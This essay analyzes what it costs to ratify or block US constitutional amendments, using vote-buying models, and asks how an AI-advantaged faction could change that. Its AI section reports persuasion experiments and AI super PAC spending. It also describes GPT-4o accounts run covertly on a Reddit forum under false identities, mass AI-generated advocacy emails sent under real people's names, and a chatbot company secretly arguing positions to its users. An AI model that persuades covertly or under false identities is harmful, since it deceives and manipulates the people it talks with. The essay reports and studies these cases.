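The size of the House makes almost no difference to a campaigner who has to win the seats at an election. Winning 201 of the 400 House seats means winning districts with about 711,000 residents in total, and winning 12 of the 24 Senate seats means winning districts with about 708,000. There are many more House races, but each district has only about 3,500 residents, so a candidate could knock on every door.

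In New Hampshire, lobbyists who want to block an amendment can ignore the House and win over only 12 senators, fewer than they would need in all but three other states. Lobbyists who want to ratify one must win over more legislators there than in any other state.

### An opponent who answers last

All these prices assume that the other side spends nothing. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) showed that when there is an opponent, the cheapest way to win a vote is usually to win more votes than necessary.

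In their model, one side wants a change and the other wants to keep things as they are. The side that wants the change first makes an offer to each legislator it wants. The other side sees those offers and makes its own, and then the legislators vote. Each side pays only for the votes it gets. Economists call the offers bribes, but an offer can represent anything legal that a legislator values, such as campaign help or spending in the district.

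A supporter can sometimes save money by buying more votes than a proposal needs. For example, suppose three legislators don't care about the outcome, the proposal needs two votes, and an opponent is willing to spend $12 to defeat it. If the supporter buys only two votes, the opponent can win by taking back either one, so the supporter has to pay $12 for each, or $24 in total. If the supporter buys all three, the opponent has to take back two, so $6 for each is enough and the total is $18, which is $6 less.

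The offers should also be equally hard to beat. *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab* (Fehrler and Schneider, 2019) describes this as leaving no "soft spots". If one legislator gets $4 and another gets $8, the opponent outbids the $4 offer, and the extra money spent on the second legislator is wasted.

### Buying 50 states

The same reasoning applies to Article V if each state is treated as a single voter. Suppose the 50 states are identical and indifferent, and an opponent is willing to spend up to *W* to stop an amendment.

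A supporter who wins *m* states can lose some of them and still succeed, as long as 38 remain. To defeat the amendment, the opponent must take back *m* − 37 states. This must cost the opponent at least *W*, so the supporter must offer each state *W*/(*m* − 37), for a total of *mW*/(*m* − 37).

| States the supporter wins | States the opponent must take back | Offer to each state | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
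| 38 | 1 | *W* | 38*W* |
| 39 | 2 | 0.50*W* | 19.5*W* |
| 42 | 5 | 0.20*W* | 8.4*W* |
| 46 | 9 | 0.11*W* | 5.1*W* |
| 50 | 13 | 0.08*W* | 3.85*W* |

Against an opponent with $10 million, winning exactly 38 states costs $380 million. Winning all 50 costs $38.5 million, or about $770,000 per state.

No other plan is cheaper. The opponent will attack the 13 states with the lowest offers, so those 13 offers must add up to at least *W*. Their average can't be higher than the average of all 50, so the 50 offers must add up to at least 50/13 of *W*, or about 3.85*W*.

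If the blocker goes first instead, and the supporter has *W* to spend, the supporter must reduce the number of refusals to 12. A blocker who wins *m* states therefore pays *mW*/(*m* − 12), which is 13*W* for 13 states, 2.5*W* for 20 and 1.32*W* for all 50. So a blocker needs to outspend the other side by about a third. A supporter needs almost four times the other side's spending, which is 2.9 times the blocker's multiple. This is the same 38-to-13 ratio as when every state costs the same.

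In this model, only one side spends anything. If the first mover can afford the full amount, the opponent has no reason to bid. If not, the first mover offers nothing, because any offer would be wasted, and the other side wins almost for free. So a lack of spending against an amendment would not show that it had no opponents.

### The hurdle factor

The hurdle factor is the number of times the opponent's spending that a campaigner must spend to win. If a proposal needs *q* votes from *n* equal members, the factor is *n*/(*n* + 1 − *q*). Myerson and Diermeier (1999), in *Bicameralism and Its Consequences for the Internal Organization of Legislatures*, used it to study how chambers organize themselves, including why some adopt supermajority rules or give certain members a veto. Le Breton, Sudhölter and Zaporozhets (2012), in *Sequential legislative lobbying*, calculated it for several real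 institutions.

Dividing the 50 states by the number needed to block an amendment gives 3.85 under Article V. The ratio would be 2 under simple majority rule, 2.9 under a two-thirds rule, and 50 under a unanimity rule, where opponents would need only one state.

The UN Security Council has a factor of 6.4. Each of its five permanent members can veto a resolution, so each must get an offer worth *W*, and the other ten members need *W*/7 each. Most amendments to Canada's constitution require the approval of seven of the ten provinces, which together must have at least half the population. The seven-province rule alone would give a factor of 2.5, but the population requirement raises it to 3. Ontario is so large that it can block an amendment with fewer partners than other provinces need, and one of the cheapest plans offers it three times as much as each of the others.

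Treating a state as one voter leaves out its two chambers. Le Breton and colleagues show that when several bodies must all agree, the supporter's factors for each body add up, because the opponent can attack whichever is weakest. A chamber that decides by simple majority has a factor of about 2, so a state with two chambers has a factor of about 4. Buying legislators in all 50 states would then cost about 15*W*. Getting the amendment through Congress adds 3.0*W* for the House and 2.9*W* for the Senate, bringing the total to about 21*W*.

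Blockers can choose the body that is easiest to hold, so they don't have to add up costs. If they go first, they would pay about 2.5*W* to hold one chamber in every state, but only 1.5*W* to hold either chamber of Congress. By this estimate, a well-funded opponent should fight an amendment in Congress, before it reaches the states.

Which side moves last under Article V may depend on whether states can rescind a ratification. Fehrler and Schneider report Groseclose and Snyder's argument that defenders of the status quo can usually wait for a proposal and then react. That fits ratification if states can rescind, because opponents can then try to win back states until the 38th ratifies. If ratifications are permanent, supporters move last. The law on rescission is unsettled, and it could determine which side has to outspend the other.

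### Cheap for both sides

These calculations don't depend on population. An indifferent state goes to whichever side offers more, so a supporter has to spend as much in Wyoming as in California, or the opponent will target Wyoming first. Equal spending in the two states comes to 67 times as much per resident in Wyoming.

The cheapest set of states for a blocker to win is also the cheapest to break up, which undermines the strategy of winning only those states. A blocker who holds only the 13 least populous states loses the block if any one of them switches. If winning a state costs the same per resident for everyone, a supporter of the amendment can break the block by winning only Wyoming, where 0.17% of Americans live.

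Population matters again if the states start out opposed to an amendment and the supporter must spend an amount *a* on each one just to make it indifferent. The supporter now pays *ma* + *mW*/(*m* − 37). Each extra state adds *a* to the cost but reduces the amount needed to keep the others' support.

Adding a 39th state cuts the second part from 38*W* to 19.5*W*, so stopping at 38 is best only if making one more state indifferent costs more than 18.5 times everything the opponent is willing to spend. If *a* is less than about a quarter of *W*, the supporter should win all 50 states. Between those two limits, the best number is roughly 37 plus the square root of 37*W*/*a*, which is about 43 states when *a* equals *W*.

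If the cost of making a state indifferent rises with population, the 39th cheapest state is Virginia, with about nine million people. Supporters with a serious opponent would probably want Virginia too, even though it would cost more than any of the 38 smaller states. They could safely stop at 38 only if the opponent had very little to spend.

Groseclose and Snyder similarly concluded that buying a bare majority in a legislature should be rare. Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, analyzed their model with a limited number of voters and showed that a condition they had thought necessary for bare majorities was not. Groseclose and Snyder acknowledged the error in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions* (2000) and repaired the result by assuming that the winner doesn't make an offer to every member of the winning coalition. The correction doesn't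 affect the Article V figures, which come from counting 50 states directly.

### Tests in the laboratory

Fehrler and Schneider had students play the two lobbyists against each other for money, while a computer cast the legislators' votes. The sessions with seven legislators had 162 students. The supporter's prize for winning was 300 points, and the opponent's was 12, 60 or 180.

The students did buy more votes than the four they needed to win. In theory, the best strategy when the legislators were almost indifferent was to make offers to all seven. Supporters made an average of 5.6 offers against an opponent with a 12-point prize and 6.3 against one with a 60-point prize. In the second case, the best offers to all seven legislators cost 109 points, while safely buying only four would have cost over 240.

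Supporters did worse when winning was expensive. When every legislator strongly preferred the status quo and the opponent's prize was 60 points, supporters should have made six offers and won every time. They averaged 3.8 offers and won 49% of the time, partly because about a third of them offered nothing. When the opponent's prize was 180 points, supporters couldn't win at a profit, and none won.

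There is weaker evidence that people understand the danger of leaving some offers easier to beat than others. With identical legislators, at least 85% of the supporters who made several winnable offers kept them equally hard to beat, but that may only require offering everyone the same amount. When legislators differed and the right offers were unequal, only about a third managed it. A real campaign would face the harder case because states differ.

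Some opponents also spent more than winning was worth to them, which accounts for 36% of the cases in which opponents won when the theory predicted they would lose. Anyone using a hurdle factor to plan a campaign should allow for this overspending, because the factor multiplies any underestimate of *W*.

Critics attack the model's fixed order of moves more than any other assumption. The economists Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman see no reason why one lobby must finish before the other starts. Fehrler and Schneider therefore ran the same contests with simultaneous offers. Supporters still bought extra votes, and they won more often. When legislators were nearly indifferent and the opponent's prize was 60 points, supporters won 90% of the time, up from 66%. But the model predicted the size of their offers much less accurately. The advice to buy a margin therefore seems fairly safe without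 a fixed order of moves, but the exact factor of 3.85 does not.

### No rival, but voters who object

A buyer may want more votes than a proposal needs to pass, even without an opponent. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024), in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, studied a committee whose members all dislike a proposal, though only each member knows how much. Members care about the result, not how they vote, so one who expects the proposal to pass anyway has little reason to turn down an offer.

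In one example, a proposal needs yes votes from two of three members, and each member's loss if it passes is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the buyer approaches only two members, both votes are decisive, so the buyer must offer each member 1, or 2 in total, to be sure of winning both. If the buyer approaches all three, each vote is less likely to be decisive, and an offer of slightly more than 8/27 each is enough. The total cost is then about 0.89, less than half the cost of buying two votes.

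They prove that, with equal offers, the cheapest plan is to approach at least about 50% more members than the threshold, or everyone if the committee is too small for that. The best number to approach rises as the members' losses vary more widely, and with enough variation it includes everyone, however large the committee. Ratification needs 38 states, and 50% more would be 57, so a supporter should approach all 50. A blocker needs 13 states and, if the states favor the amendment, should approach at least 19.

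If losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formula gives a cost of about 5.0 for winning 38 of 50 states, compared with 38 for approaching only the 38 states needed. Blocking costs about 1.7, so ratifying again costs roughly three times as much, although this model has no opponent and no last move.

When a proposal needs more than half the votes, raising the threshold raises the buyer's cost. If the vote must be unanimous, every vote is decisive, so the buyer must pay all 50 states the full amount, for a total of 50. Adding states offers less protection. With 100 states and a threshold of 76, the cost would rise from 5.0 to only 7.1, because each state would be less likely to decide the result.

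This kind of cheap victory depends on members deciding at the same time. State legislatures ratify one after another, and the count is public. The legislature that would be the 38th to ratify knows its vote is decisive, so it would have good reason to hold out for more. Louis-Sidois and Musolff find that approaching every member is still worthwhile when members vote in sequence, though sequential voting costs more than simultaneous voting in small committees and less in large ones.

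### Convictions and parties

The factor of 3.85 depends on the opponent making the last offer. In *Vote Buying*, Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky (2008) let both sides keep raising their offers until one gives up. The factor disappears when the sides compete with promises that the winner must keep. The side that starts behind then wins if its stake exceeds the other's by at least the cost of winning over enough voters for a majority. Dekel and his coauthors note that the result extends to other voting rules. If all 50 states were indifferent, supporters of an amendment would therefore need only a slightly larger stake than their opponents, whatever the threshold.

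In that model the money goes to voters near the middle, whose support decides the result. Under Article V the equivalent would be the states around 38th place, ranked from most to least favorable, and these could be of any size. For the Equal Rights Amendment they probably included Illinois, which had a three-fifths rule and 11 million people. A campaigner looking for small states instead would have found that nearly all had already ratified.

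The cost of winning a state also depends on its legislators' convictions. If they strongly oppose an amendment, the state is nearly free for blockers and may be out of reach for supporters. Lobbyists may not be buying votes at all. Hall and Deardorff (2006) describe lobbying as a subsidy, in which lobbyists supply legislators with information and labor to pursue goals they already share. That help would be especially useful in New Hampshire, where legislators earn $100 a year and most have no staff of their own. But it makes allies more effective without converting anyone, so a side with too few allies in a state can't win it at any price until an election changes the legislature.

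Le Breton and colleagues note that if the members of a party always vote together, the players selling votes are the parties, not the legislators. Since Republicans and Democrats each control a chamber in enough states to block an amendment, there would be two players, each with a veto, instead of 50 states. The hurdle factor would be only 2, but that assumes both parties are indifferent. On abortion or guns, no realistic sum would persuade the opposing party.

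A state is cheapest to win when neither party has made the question its own and nobody will pay much to defeat it. The Twenty-seventh Amendment, for which Gregory Watson ran a letter-writing campaign, met both conditions. Few politicians wanted to defend congressional pay raises in public, so *W*, the amount opponents would pay, was close to zero, and supporters could afford even a large multiple of it.

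## What an advantage in AI would change

An AI-advantaged faction is a group whose AI lets it persuade, lobby, organize or gather information far more cheaply than its rivals. It could be a company that keeps its best model to itself, a party that the company favors, or a government. AI lowers some parts of the price of a state much more than others, so it could also change which states are cheapest.

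Money earned from AI is a separate advantage from having better AI. A company that has grown rich by selling AI can buy television time and hire lobbyists, but it pays the same rates as any other donor. A small group could also have much better AI but little money. Experiments have measured how well AI persuades, and the 2026 elections showed what the industry's money could do, but there is little evidence about a faction with both advantages.

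Better AI is an advantage only while rivals lack something similar, and any campaign can rent a leading chatbot. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared four companies' chatbots with a campaign video about letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition. In August 2025, a conversation with the most persuasive chatbot, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, raised support by 22.4 percentage points. The least persuasive, xAI's Grok 4, raised it by 18.8 points, and the video raised it by 13.5. The strongest chatbot was therefore 3.6 points ahead of the weakest, which was 5.3 points ahead of the video. Results on the minimum wage had the same pattern. A campaign that rented any of the four would have had most of the benefit, though an unreleased model could be further ahead of its rivals than these were of each other.

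### What AI can do in a conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. It describes four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human who tried to change their mind, and then rated the proposal again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was an AI or a human. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

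The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the proposals themselves, averaged eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. These were the average shifts, compared with the group that had the unrelated chat:

| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
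| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
| AI | 12.9 |

The shifts measure how far people moved on the scale, not how many changed sides. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

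AI's lead seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. The groups that made more claims persuaded more, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. The link between claims and persuasion may not hold for every model, since Chen, Kalla and Le found that telling chatbots to rely on information made no difference on average and made GPT-4.1 less persuasive.

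In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and the canvassers raised them by 7 pence. An amendment campaign would also need people to act, for example by calling their legislators. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by some of the same researchers, reports that conversations with AI made people more likely to take real political actions, such as signing a petition. It also reports no correlation between how much a conversation changed people's opinions and how much it changed what they did, so the chatbot that is best at changing opinions may not be the best at getting people to call their legislators.

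Most of the effect on opinions fades. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) had found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. A conversation in the week before a legislature votes could matter, but an amendment can be before the states for seven years. To hold a state's opinion that long, a campaign would have to keep persuading the same people.

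### Outside the laboratory

Some writers doubt that these results carry over to real campaigns. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency had access to superhuman persuasion, we should see it working by now, and that there is no evidence of this. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) puts AI's overall persuasive ability between an average person's and an average professional's. Linch also points out that the donations in the Save the Children experiment were fractions of a pound, which may reveal little about larger decisions.

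Linch describes one case where AI did better in the field than in a test. In OpenAI's test, human raters placed GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of those written by people on a Reddit forum where users try to change each other's views. Researchers in Zurich then secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on the forum, and the accounts reached the 98th percentile. Some accounts used false identities, including that of a rape victim. A faction willing to lie might therefore persuade more people than the laboratory results suggest, at least until somebody exposed it.

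The best field evidence is less alarming. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some, the chatbot secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point. Others used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points. Since chatbots can't force anyone to have an openly persuasive conversation, the researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies.

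That conclusion is convincing for an ordinary campaign, which has to find people willing to argue with its chatbot, but less so for a company that runs a popular chatbot and already has its users' attention. If the company shifted its users' support by an average of one percentage point, it would gain about one supporter for every hundred users, at almost no extra cost. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that even if every campaign can use the best models, the companies that control them can decide which positions the models will produce arguments for.

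An obscure amendment would rarely come up in conversation, though, so even one point may be too high an estimate for a ratification campaign. A company could also lose many users if they caught it arguing in secret.

### The cost of a persuaded voter

For most campaigns, the expensive part of AI persuasion is getting people to talk. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 for each voter it persuades, compared with $100 for video ads. They used three ways to recruit people for a conversation:

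| Method | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Ads on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| Ads on Meta's platforms offering $1 for a conversation | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a site that pays people to take surveys | $2.39 | $48 |

The last column assumes that one conversation in 20 produces a lasting change of mind, based on a shift of about five percentage points that remained weeks later. Running the AI cost about five cents per conversation, so making it free would reduce the total cost by at most about 2%.

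The comparison with ads is shaky. The researchers assumed that an ad's effect in real life is only 1% of its effect in an experiment, the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked. At the median estimate of 14%, an ad would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than a chatbot. The researchers didn't reduce the chatbot's effect at all, although they noticed that people recruited on Meta engaged with it less than people on Prolific did.

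Chatbots have become more persuasive since then. In the August 2025 experiment, the four models raised support for in-state tuition by an average of 20 points, compared with about 13 for the older model used for the cost estimate. If the same share of the effect lasts, the cost falls by about a third, to between $32 and $49.

The supply of willing listeners limits such a campaign more than money does. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad that offered $1, only 73 had a conversation in which they wrote at least two messages. The 13 least populous states have about 12.1 million adults. If the ad reached half of them and got the same response, it would lead to about 54,000 conversations and persuade about 2,700 people, or about 200 per state, for roughly $200,000 in total. By comparison, Democrats fell short of winning six more legislative chambers in November 2026 by an average of several hundred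 votes each.

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that some campaigns used AI text messages in 2026 to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. These texts cost little to send, but a conversation starts only if the recipient replies.

### Letters to legislators

Voters don't vote on ratification, so a faction might use its AI to lobby legislators instead. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 35,000 emails on six issues to some 7,200 state legislators, nearly all in the country. People wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the rest. On three issues, legislators answered both kinds about equally often. On the other three, the response rate for GPT-3's emails was about two percentage points lower on average.

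GPT-3 wrote far worse than today's models, so a legislator is now unlikely to spot an AI-written letter by its style. But Kreps and Kriner measured replies, not votes, and an office can answer a letter politely and then ignore it.

Advocates have since used AI to try to influence real decisions. In 2025 the air quality regulator for the Los Angeles area received more than 20,000 emails opposing new rules on gas heaters, and its board narrowly rejected the rules that June. The Los Angeles Times later reported that a company selling AI-powered advocacy software had generated the emails, and that some of the supposed senders told the regulator they hadn't written to it. It is unclear whether the emails changed any board member's vote.

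Once officials know that letters cost almost nothing to produce, they can learn little about what people want by counting them. Mass letters are also easier to pass off as genuine in a large district. A thousand letters to a Texas state senator could come from one resident in a thousand, but the same number sent to a member of the New Hampshire House would have to come from more than a quarter of the district, including its children. That member could also ask neighbors about the letters.

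A faction could also have its AI argue with legislators directly. Its advantage over human lobbyists would probably be smaller than in the experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. They also tested only conversations between strangers, whereas a good lobbyist may have known a legislator for years.

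AI may be more useful for helping legislators who already agree with a faction. It can draft a resolution, summarize testimony or prepare answers to objections, the kind of help Hall and Deardorff regard as the core of lobbying. But legislators could get much of the same help from an ordinary chatbot, so the faction gains an edge only if its AI is much better than what everyone else can use.

No published experiment has tested AI persuasion aimed at a ratification vote. The studies of voters measured opinions, signatures and small donations, and the study of legislators measured replies. A ratification campaign would also need persuaded residents to contact their legislators, the legislators to believe that the messages are sincere, and enough legislators to change their votes. Much of the effect could be lost at each step, and multiplying the results of separate experiments would not give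 a reliable estimate of how much.

### AI money in the 2026 elections

The AI industry spent heavily on the 2026 elections, but its side lost most of the best-known races it spent on. Much of the money went through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress.

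They were divided over regulation. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones. Its donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has received large donations from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him in the Democratic primary. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins 2026) reports that three other AI groups spent nearly $19 million supporting him. Bores came a close second, even though his side spent more than twice as much. The winner, Micah Lasher, also supported AI safety laws, so Leading the Future gained little from Bores's defeat. Axios' *AI money finds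 resistance on the campaign trail* quotes an advocate of AI regulation who says that Bores was polling in single digits until the attacks made him famous. The advocate isn't neutral, but the attacks plausibly helped Bores.

White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive federal races called in the general election and won two. In the remaining race, the AI groups had backed opposing sides. The super PACs spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those twelve races and $28.3 million on the winning side.

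These results are weaker evidence about AI money than they seem. More than $64 million of the money spent on losing candidates came from the crypto industry and went to a single Senate race in Ohio. All nine losing candidates were also Republicans, in a year when Democrats made large gains almost everywhere, and they might have lost even with more money. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated shortly before the election that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The largest amount the AI industry spent on one of those races, about $4 million to $5 million, supported the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who also lost.

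The donors did much better in primaries. According to White's *Election results*, crypto and AI groups spent $133.8 million on primaries for 88 seats and got the result they wanted in 80. But White also writes that they often gave to candidates who were almost certain to win anyway, so the high success rate doesn't show that the money changed the results. The donations may still earn gratitude, which could help the donors when a legislator votes on an amendment.

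State races matter more here because state legislators ratify amendments. Jenkins reports that more than $20 million of AI money had gone to state-level races by August 2026, mostly from Meta and Google. Meta's super PACs were prepared to spend $65 million. Most of the AI groups' ads didn't discuss AI.

The money had gone largely to eight states: Alabama, California, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, Ohio, South Dakota and Texas. Only South Dakota is among the 13 least populous. This pattern makes sense for companies worried about regulation, since a California law affects far more of their customers than a Wyoming law does. The 2026 elections therefore did not test a strategy of concentrating on small states.

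Leading the Future endorsed 18 Republican candidates for state legislatures in Arizona, Florida, Georgia, Michigan, Mississippi, Pennsylvania, Texas and Utah. Democrats then won at least one chamber from Republicans in five of those states. The 18 may still have won their own seats, but a few friendly members don't give a group the control of chambers it needs to ratify or block an amendment.

Opposing the industry didn't hurt candidates much either. Doug Fiefia won his race for the Utah state Senate after he had criticized AI money for months and the White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill.

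### When reaching people becomes cheap

Suppose winning a state costs $5 million plus a fixed amount for each resident. The $5 million covers whatever a campaign needs in any state, such as lawyers, local staff and lobbyists. The figures are invented, but they show what happens if AI makes it much cheaper to reach and persuade people:

| Cost per resident | Wyoming | California | 13 smallest states | 13 largest states | 38 smallest states |
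|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10.9 million | $399 million | $216 million | $2,178 million | $1,568 million |
| $1 | $5.6 million | $44 million | $80 million | $276 million | $328 million |
| 10 cents | $5.1 million | $8.9 million | $67 million | $86 million | $204 million |

At $10 per resident, California costs about 37 times as much as Wyoming. At $1 it costs eight times as much, and at 10 cents less than twice as much. The $5 million makes up less than half the price of every state at $10 per resident, but more than half at 10 cents.

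Cheap persuasion removes much of the savings from targeting small states. Someone trying to block an amendment would save 90% by choosing the 13 smallest states instead of the 13 largest if persuasion cost $10 per resident, but only 23% if it cost 10 cents. With savings that small, other differences between states, such as which party controls a chamber, could matter more than size.

An advantage in AI that lowers the cost per resident also helps supporters of an amendment more than opponents. Winning the 38 smallest states costs 7.3 times as much as winning the 13 smallest at $10 per resident, but 3.1 times as much at 10 cents. The ratio can't fall below 2.9, because supporters still need 38 states and opponents need 13.

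A conversation now costs much more than 10 cents. The recruitment tests suggest that a campaign would have to pay about $3 per resident, and at that price California would still cost 18 times as much as Wyoming. Better AI would do little to lower the price, because nearly all of the $3 pays for people's attention. A company that already runs a popular chatbot could get the cost close to 10 cents, but the eight-week experiment suggests that it would get a much weaker effect for its money.

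The example also keeps the $5 million fixed, but AI could reduce it too by researching each legislature's rules, tracking committees and drafting testimony. If the cost per state and the cost per resident both fell to a hundredth of their original level, California would again cost 37 times as much as Wyoming. State size loses its importance only if persuading residents gets cheaper faster than everything else a campaign has to do in a state.

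That seems likely, because part of the cost per state is for things that AI can't easily supply. Somebody still has to win over as many legislators as before. If reaching residents cost nothing, the number and convictions of a state's legislators would matter more than its population.

Trust may become scarcer as AI spreads. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports that people in the United States and Britain found campaign outreach less acceptable, and more threatening to their freedom, when its purpose was to persuade them. In Britain, they were also less willing to take part. A campaign that contacts every resident of a small state several times could quickly lose their goodwill, and it would have few other people there to win over.

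Money would be a smaller obstacle. In the example, winning the 13 smallest states at 10 cents per resident costs $67 million, close to the $65 million that Meta's super PACs were ready to spend on state races in 2026.

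## Could a faction win by concentrating on the cheapest states?

If a faction with much better AI than its rivals concentrated on the cheapest states, it would find blocking an amendment far easier than ratifying one. Ratifying would require getting the amendment through Congress and then winning 38 states, including some that disagree with the faction, while blocking would require only the 13 friendliest states. The faction may not even have to spend money to win those 13, since a party that shares its view can already block the amendment.

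The case for concentrating on cheap states depends on six claims:

1. Only the number of states matters, not the number of people in them.
2. Some states cost much less to win than others.
3. The faction can identify the cheap states, and there are enough of them.
4. Better AI produces votes in legislative chambers.
5. Rivals can't match the faction's effort in those states.
6. The faction's wins last long enough to decide the result.

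### Only the number of states matters

Once an amendment reaches the states, a faction could win by concentrating on the cheapest ones. A blocker can ignore everything that happens before then, but a supporter must first get the amendment through the House, which takes votes from the large states.

A faction therefore needs an amendment that is already popular in large states, unless it revives an old proposal or gets a convention called. If the amendment is popular there, the extra weight of small states matters much less.

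An amendment ratified by states with two fifths of the people would be valid, but the other three fifths might resist it. Hamilton expected large states to revolt against such a minority. A faction that blocks an amendment runs less of this risk because the Constitution stays the same.

### Some states are cheaper

States differ greatly in population and in the number of legislators a lobbyist has to win over. But a small population doesn't seem to make a legislature quicker to take up new ideas. The economists DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, studied 602 policies that states adopted between the 1950s and the 2010s. They found no reliable sign that a state's population or income affected how quickly it adopted a policy that another state had introduced. (They left out Alaska and Hawaii, where the records are patchy.)

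States' decisions about Medicaid also show how little money can do against party loyalty. The Affordable Care Act offered states money to extend Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, to more adults. The federal government paid the whole cost for newly eligible people until 2016 and 90% after that. Republican-voting states still held out longer, although a larger share of their residents would have benefited. When the original Medicaid program began in 1966, on less generous terms, 37 states joined within two years, and a state's voting pattern made no difference to how soon it joined.

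No lobby could offer a state as much as the federal government did, so on a question that divides the parties, some states would refuse any amount a faction could offer. This is a much bigger problem for supporters, who can skip only the 12 most expensive states, than for blockers, who can skip 37. If neither party has taken a side, an amendment might spread as the original Medicaid program did, and price would matter more.

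### Finding enough cheap states

Anyone can rank the states by population in a few minutes. A faction with good AI could also read the committee records and voting histories of all 50 legislatures to estimate which members are undecided. Those estimates would still be uncertain, and a campaign that targets only as many states as it needs would fail if it lost even one of them.

Suppose the faction has a 95% chance of winning each state it targets and the states decide independently. Its chance of winning all of them is 51% if it targets exactly 13 states to block an amendment, but only 14% if it targets exactly 38 to ratify one.

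Both sides can improve their odds by targeting a few more states than they need. An opponent who targets 16 states gets the 13 needed to block an amendment about 99% of the time. A supporter has to target 44 to be as confident of getting the 38 needed to ratify it. The 44 smallest states include Ohio, Georgia, North Carolina, Michigan, New Jersey and Virginia, so the supporter would be running a national campaign.

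### Turning better AI into votes

The evidence is weakest on this question. Chatbots change people's opinions in experiments, but nobody has tested them on a ratification vote, and the AI industry lost most of the best-known races it spent money on in 2026.

The claim is most plausible for legislatures that are short of staff. South Dakota, one of the 13 least populous states, has the smallest legislative staff in the country, according to the head of its Legislative Research Council. *Artificial intelligence crept into lawmaking in 2026, prompting excitement — and concern* (Hult, 2026) describes how members there used AI. Representative Kent Roe runs all his bill drafts through Grok, xAI's chatbot. Senator Amber Hulse had two days to find out how other states' laws treat people who don't report a suicide threat, and AI summaries showed her where to look. A faction with better tools could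 make its allies in such a legislature considerably more effective.

The bills in Hult's account didn't do well, though. Representative John Hughes told a committee that he was "astounded" by what Grok had done for his property tax bill, and the committee rejected the bill the same morning. Members also voted down the bill that Hulse had researched with AI, because of what she called policy concerns. Three or four bills can't prove much.

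AI may not save much drafting time. Congressional staff write bills with Claude and ChatGPT, but lawyers for Congress say that repairing an AI-drafted bill takes longer than drafting it (Stan 2026, *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*). Ratification also needs hardly any drafting, because the text of the amendment is already fixed.

A faction needs less from its AI to block an amendment than to ratify one, because blocking only requires legislators to do nothing. In some states, persuading one committee chair not to schedule a hearing may be enough.

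### Rivals with similar AI

A faction that kept its best model to itself could have a large advantage over rivals using rented models. It could also start work in small states before anyone else was paying attention. But opponents can block an amendment by holding only 13 states, so a faction that supports one has to stay ahead in 38 at once.

Game theorists call this kind of contest a Colonel Blotto game, in which opponents divide their forces among several battlefields. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Electoral College and Election Fraud*, explain why the outcome is hard to predict. If one side puts more resources into a state, the other has more reason to defend that state, but also more reason to attack the states the first side has neglected. A faction that concentrates on a few states therefore can't assume either that its rivals will follow it there or that they will stay away.

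### Backlash

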